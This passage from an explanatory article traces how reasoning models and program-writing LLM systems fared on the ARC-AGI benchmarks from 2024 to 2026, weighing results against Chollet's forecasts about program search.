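Reasoning models have improved a great deal since then. In December 2026 Faisal reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The model needed a special test set-up to reach that score.

### The rules that reasoning models state

If a chain of thought works as a program, the model should be able to state a rule that fits the demonstrations. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested this on 480 ConceptARC puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025). They asked the released o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the output grid and the rule behind it, then judged by hand whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the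 demonstrations through some other pattern, or did not fit them. For comparison, they used rules that people had written in an earlier study.

o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles at medium effort when given the grids as numbers, while people solved 73%. In a similar run with Python available, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. People had also seen coloured pictures, so their rules could not use the numbers that stand for colours, as some of the models' rules did.

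In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong test grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which did not fit the demonstrations. A program search would have run o3's rule on the demonstrations and rejected it. Chollet had identified the lack of such a check as the weakness of programs written in English.

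Other results support his comparison with programs. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the model's grid matched the rule it stated, whether or not the rule was right. The models also sometimes found the right rule and applied it badly. When o3 saw the puzzles as pictures and could use Python, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but drew the right grid for only 29.2%.

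Mondorf and colleagues found a similar lack of reliability by giving each puzzle ten test inputs. Even the best model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A correct Python program would always get all ten right, while a model that knows the rule but applies it correctly only 90% of the time would do so on 35% of puzzles. The researchers also found that puzzles clustered by operation inside the models, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the full rules were quite different. This fits Chollet's idea that an LLM stores reusable operations, so it gives the wide reading some support.

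### Two of the June claims

Chollet had been "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% within a year, but o3-preview passed that mark in six months. He could reply that o3 is not an LLM in the sense he meant, since he wrote in his December analysis that it fixes the "fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm". The programmer Simon Willison also doubted that o3 was still an LLM. But the people Patel was quoting in June had proposed an LLM with reinforcement learning on top, and the evidence suggests that OpenAI built that. Chollet was wrong about their version of the claim, though he had hedged.

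His doubt was better founded for publicly available models. The released o3 reached only 53% in April 2025, and a comparison by ARC Prize that June still recommended it for the highest accuracy. Reaching 80% also took a great deal of money, since o3-preview fell short of it with 6 samples per puzzle.

Chollet also had an intuition that the reasoning part would be "very hard and unobvious", while Patel's friends called it "relatively straightforward" and expected it within a couple of years. o3-preview arrived six months later. DeepSeek followed a month after that with a training method that, for R1-Zero, amounted to rewarding right answers. Commenters on *o3* pointed out that rumours of OpenAI's reasoning project went back to November 2023, so the work had probably taken more than a year at one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, and it may well have been hard. But if the rumours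 were right, OpenAI already had an early version when Chollet spoke, and his opponents were right about the timing and even somewhat too cautious.

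## Language models that write programs and run them

A computer can check a rule written in Python by running it on a puzzle's demonstrations, which it cannot do with a rule written in English. Since June 2024 a series of systems have relied on this check. An LLM reads the puzzle and writes a program, and the computer runs it on each demonstration input. If any output is wrong, the system discards the program or returns it to the LLM for revision. If the program reproduces every demonstration, the system runs it on the test input to get the answer. These systems come closer to the narrow reading of Chollet's forecast than retrained networks or o3 do, because they search over runnable programs and use a neural network to decide which ones to try.

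In the colour-filling puzzle, an LLM might begin with a program that fills only the row containing the coloured cell. That program fails because it turns 0 0 / 4 0 into 0 0 / 4 4 instead of 4 4 / 4 4. The LLM might then write one that fills the grid with the largest number in the left-hand column. This program passes because the coloured cell is on the left in all three demonstrations, but it turns the test grid 0 0 / 0 8 into zeros. Since a program can pass all the demonstrations and still be wrong, it helps to collect many programs that pass and take their most common answer.

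The program search that won the 2020 contest also ran its candidates on the demonstrations, but it used only handwritten basic operations and no neural network. Such a search tests each candidate very quickly, but it has little information about which candidates are plausible and cannot express a rule that its operations don't cover. An LLM takes far longer over each program, but it bases the program on the puzzle and can use anything it has learned about Python.

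### Greenblatt's experiment with GPT-4o

Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, published the experiment that Patel had mentioned on the podcast. It took about six days of work and used OpenAI's GPT-4o without extra training.

GPT-4o received each puzzle as images and as several kinds of text, along with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning that Greenblatt had written by hand. It wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle. The system picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o each program's output and the correct output, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. It then submitted the three most common answers from the programs that gave the correct output for every demonstration. The scores below are for 100 puzzles from the public evaluation set.

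| Version | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts pooled | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts pooled, plus revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs raised the score by about 3 points. At that rate, Greenblatt would have needed about 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50% without revision, roughly twelve times as many as the system wrote. Even with revision, reaching 70% would have taken around 2 million programs per puzzle. With 100 puzzles, the standard error of the score is about 5 points.

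The same method scored 72% on easier puzzles from the training set. According to ARC Prize, it scored 43% on the semi-private set, using 2,048 programs per puzzle. That put it at the top of the new leaderboard for systems that use commercial models. The semi-private result matters more than the 50% on the public puzzles, because GPT-4o's training data had included the public puzzles. The 50% was also not a record, since Jack Cole's older system had scored slightly higher on the same puzzles with the same three attempts.

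### Program search or scale

Chollet replied that anyone who generates many programs, runs each to check it and keeps those that work is "doing program synthesis (aka 'discrete program search')". He saw the LLM as the guide that such a search needs, and he had already accepted the approach on the podcast.

Greenblatt thought the result counted against Chollet's view that LLMs are frozen when in use and learn nothing from a new puzzle. He argued that if scoring 50% requires at least a little learning on each puzzle, selecting from about 6,000 programs could not supply all of that learning, since 6,000 random Python programs would almost never include the right one. He concluded that GPT-4o must have learned something from the demonstrations in its prompt, though much less competently than a person would. Greenblatt attributed the performance to "scale and 6 days of iteration" and expected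 scale to solve ARC as it had solved other benchmarks.

Chollet's and Greenblatt's positions conflict less than they seem to. Chollet was describing the whole system, which is a program search. Greenblatt was asking why such a short search worked, and it worked because the LLM guided it very well. But this weakens Chollet's account of LLMs as stores of old programs, because a model that could only retrieve old programs would not have guided the search so well on puzzles with new rules.

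A critic in the discussion of the post objected that the claim that ARC needs a hybrid has little content if any LLM with a Python interpreter counts as one. Another commenter answered that the claim could still turn out to be false, because an LLM might solve the puzzles by writing the answer grids directly from a prompt. Six months later o3-preview probably did that, if Lambert's account of it is right.

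### Programs that improve over generations

Greenblatt's system revised its programs once. Jeremy Berman's system, described in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), revised them over as many as four generations, in a process modeled on biological evolution. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a first batch of Python functions. The system ranked them by how many demonstrations they reproduced, and then by how many individual cells they got right. Claude then tried to improve the best functions, called "parents", and the cycle repeated. The ranking determined which unfinished attempts to develop further, a task Chollet had wanted to give to a second neural network.

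Ranking can discard useful ideas. If thirty functions solve the first two demonstrations and one solves only the third, a system that keeps the top ten will lose the one that solves the third. Berman therefore added a second track that gives Claude several parent functions together, chosen to solve as many of the demonstrations as possible between them.

The system wrote up to 500 functions per puzzle and scored 53.6% in December 2024. That was ten points above Greenblatt's score on the same leaderboard, with about a quarter as many programs. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model than the GPT-4o that Greenblatt used, so the method alone doesn't account for the improvement.

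Berman gave up Python for ARC-AGI-2, the harder set released the next year, arguing in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that the new rules often depend on context in ways that make code long and brittle. The 2025 system evolves instructions in English, and a second LLM tests them by following them on the demonstrations. This restores some of the checking that o3's chain of thought lacked, but the second LLM, unlike a Python interpreter, can make mistakes in following the instructions. The system is a borderline case on the narrow reading of Chollet's forecast.

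Eric Pang stayed with Python and had his system build a library of useful functions as it worked. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists Berman's system, running on xAI's Grok 4, at 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and Pang's at 77.1% and 26.0%. The gap of about 3 points suggests Python was less of an obstacle than Berman thought.

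Greenblatt's and Berman's systems left the LLM unchanged. SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, also trains the LLM on records of its own searches, so that it gets better at writing and repairing programs. In this respect SOAR is closer to what Chollet had in mind, because the model that guides the search also learns from it. ARC Prize (2025) reports that SOAR raised open models to as much as 52% on ARC-AGI-1, with no hand-written operations and no human solutions to learn from. SOAR won the $20,000 second paper prize of 2025.

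The approach did not carry over easily to harder puzzles. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes spending three months extending SOAR to ARC-AGI-2 and scoring 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two puzzles out of 120.

### What ARC Prize means by a refinement loop

ARC Prize calls the method these systems share a "refinement loop", and called it the central theme of 2025. A refinement loop improves a program step by step, using feedback on how well the current version works. ARC Prize's first examples were Berman's and Pang's systems, which generate many candidate programs, test them to get feedback, and repeat until a program gives the right answer for every demonstration.

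Chollet and colleagues apply the term "refinement loop" to test-time training, tiny networks trained from scratch, and chains of thought that a second model checks, as well as to written programs. By that definition, almost every high-scoring system of 2025 was a refinement loop, including the three retrained networks that took the top places in that year's contest. The success of refinement loops therefore supports the wide reading of the forecast, but it doesn't show whether searching over runnable programs was the right approach.

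### The 2026 contest

The best program-writing systems of 2025 used commercial models, which contestants could not use offline. The 2026 contest kept both that restriction and the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a system needed to score 85% on the private set to earn a $150,000 bonus. The $275,000 Grand Prize was for the best write-up of a solution, which judges scored on six criteria.

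ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. Faisal reported that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and that Tufa Labs came second. The four teams above 85% shared the bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen won the Grand Prize.

Neither article explains how Chen's system works. Faisal credits the year's results to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe a program search, a retrained network or a combination of the two. The winning solutions are open source, but Chen's score alone doesn't show which reading of the forecast the winning entry supports.

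The entry Frieder described is easier to classify. Several agents, all running the Chinese open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, work on a puzzle in separate workspaces, where each writes and tests programs. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. The model has 176 billion parameters, so Frieder had to remove parts of it and store much of the rest at three-bit precision to run it on four modest Nvidia L4 chips within twelve hours. The best version scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which is separate from the private ranking that decided the prizes.

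Frieder's entry satisfies the narrow reading on most points. It writes programs, runs them on the demonstrations and uses a neural network to choose what to try. But the LLM is an agent that decides what to write and test, with Python as one of its tools, whereas Chollet gave it a supporting role. The refiner can also revise an answer after a program produces it, so the final grid need not be any program's output.

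### The loop or the model inside it

Between 2024 and 2026, both the loops and the LLMs inside them improved, and most record scores came from systems that changed both at once. A few comparisons hold one roughly fixed.

Berman ran the cleanest comparison between revising programs and writing more new ones, using 60 training puzzles and 200 calls to Claude per puzzle. A single generation of 200 functions solved 42 puzzles, and four generations of 50 solved 45. Nineteen of those 45 solutions came from the later generations, so revision clearly contributed, but a net gain of three puzzles could easily be chance. Greenblatt's revision step had a bigger effect. It added 13 points with GPT-4o, and the extra programs alone would explain only about 2 of them.

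The largest gain for a fixed model on ARC-AGI-2 came from Poetiq, a start-up that built a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Chollet and colleagues verified that the loop raised Gemini's score from 31% to 54%. It also raised the cost per puzzle about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. They give no score for Gemini alone on a similar budget, so repeated sampling with the same amount of computing might have produced some of the gain.

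Poetiq then switched the model to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its X-High setting, and the system reached 75% at under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The better model brought a similar gain and cut the cost by about three-quarters. This comparison is rougher because Poetiq also adjusted the prompt and the code, and the 75% is for public puzzles.

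Newer models also caught up with older loops without needing an external loop themselves. Berman's 2025 system needed an elaborate search to score 29.4% with Grok 4. By December of that year, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31% on its own, and ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle. Similarly, a year earlier, o3-preview scored 75.7% in the same month as Berman's 53.6%. Reasoning models do some proposing and checking within their chains of thought, and ARC Prize expects companies to build more of these loops into the models they sell, which would make it harder to separate the model from the loop.

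If an LLM writes a correct program for a puzzle once in 100,000 independent attempts, a loop that samples 2,000 programs has about a 2% chance of finding one. With a better LLM that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 86%. If the LLM succeeds once in ten attempts, 20 programs give an 88% chance, so most of the search is unnecessary. A loop therefore helps most with puzzles that the model can solve occasionally. The difference in LLMs probably explains much of the gap between Trelis's 1.67% and Frieder's 87.22%, although Frieder also had a more elaborate loop and credits the result to a combination of many choices.

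AlexNot, which Case and Danger built without a neural network, gives some idea of how much program search can do alone. It evolves programs, favouring short ones that reproduce the demonstrations with few errors, and uses hand-written detectors for symmetry-like regularities and other patterns to guide what it tries. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set in about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. Trelis scored much lower with LLM-written Python, though on a different set, so a weak neural guide can be worse than good hand-written ones. But AlexNot still fell far short of the 2026 agents, and adding it to NVARC's network brought no clear gain.

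Some of the models' advantage may come from familiarity with ARC. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data probably contained a lot of ARC material and that this was helping models on both sets, by an amount it could not measure. Checking programs against the demonstrations does not remove this advantage, because an LLM trained on similar puzzles will also be better at guessing which program to write.

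The surrounding software can matter even more on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% alone and 85.1% inside NVIDIA's software, while the older GPT-5.5 reached 50.2% with a similar set-up. Software can also raise scores without searching for programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a rise from 62.7% to 98.6% when the test set-up preserved the model's reasoning between requests.
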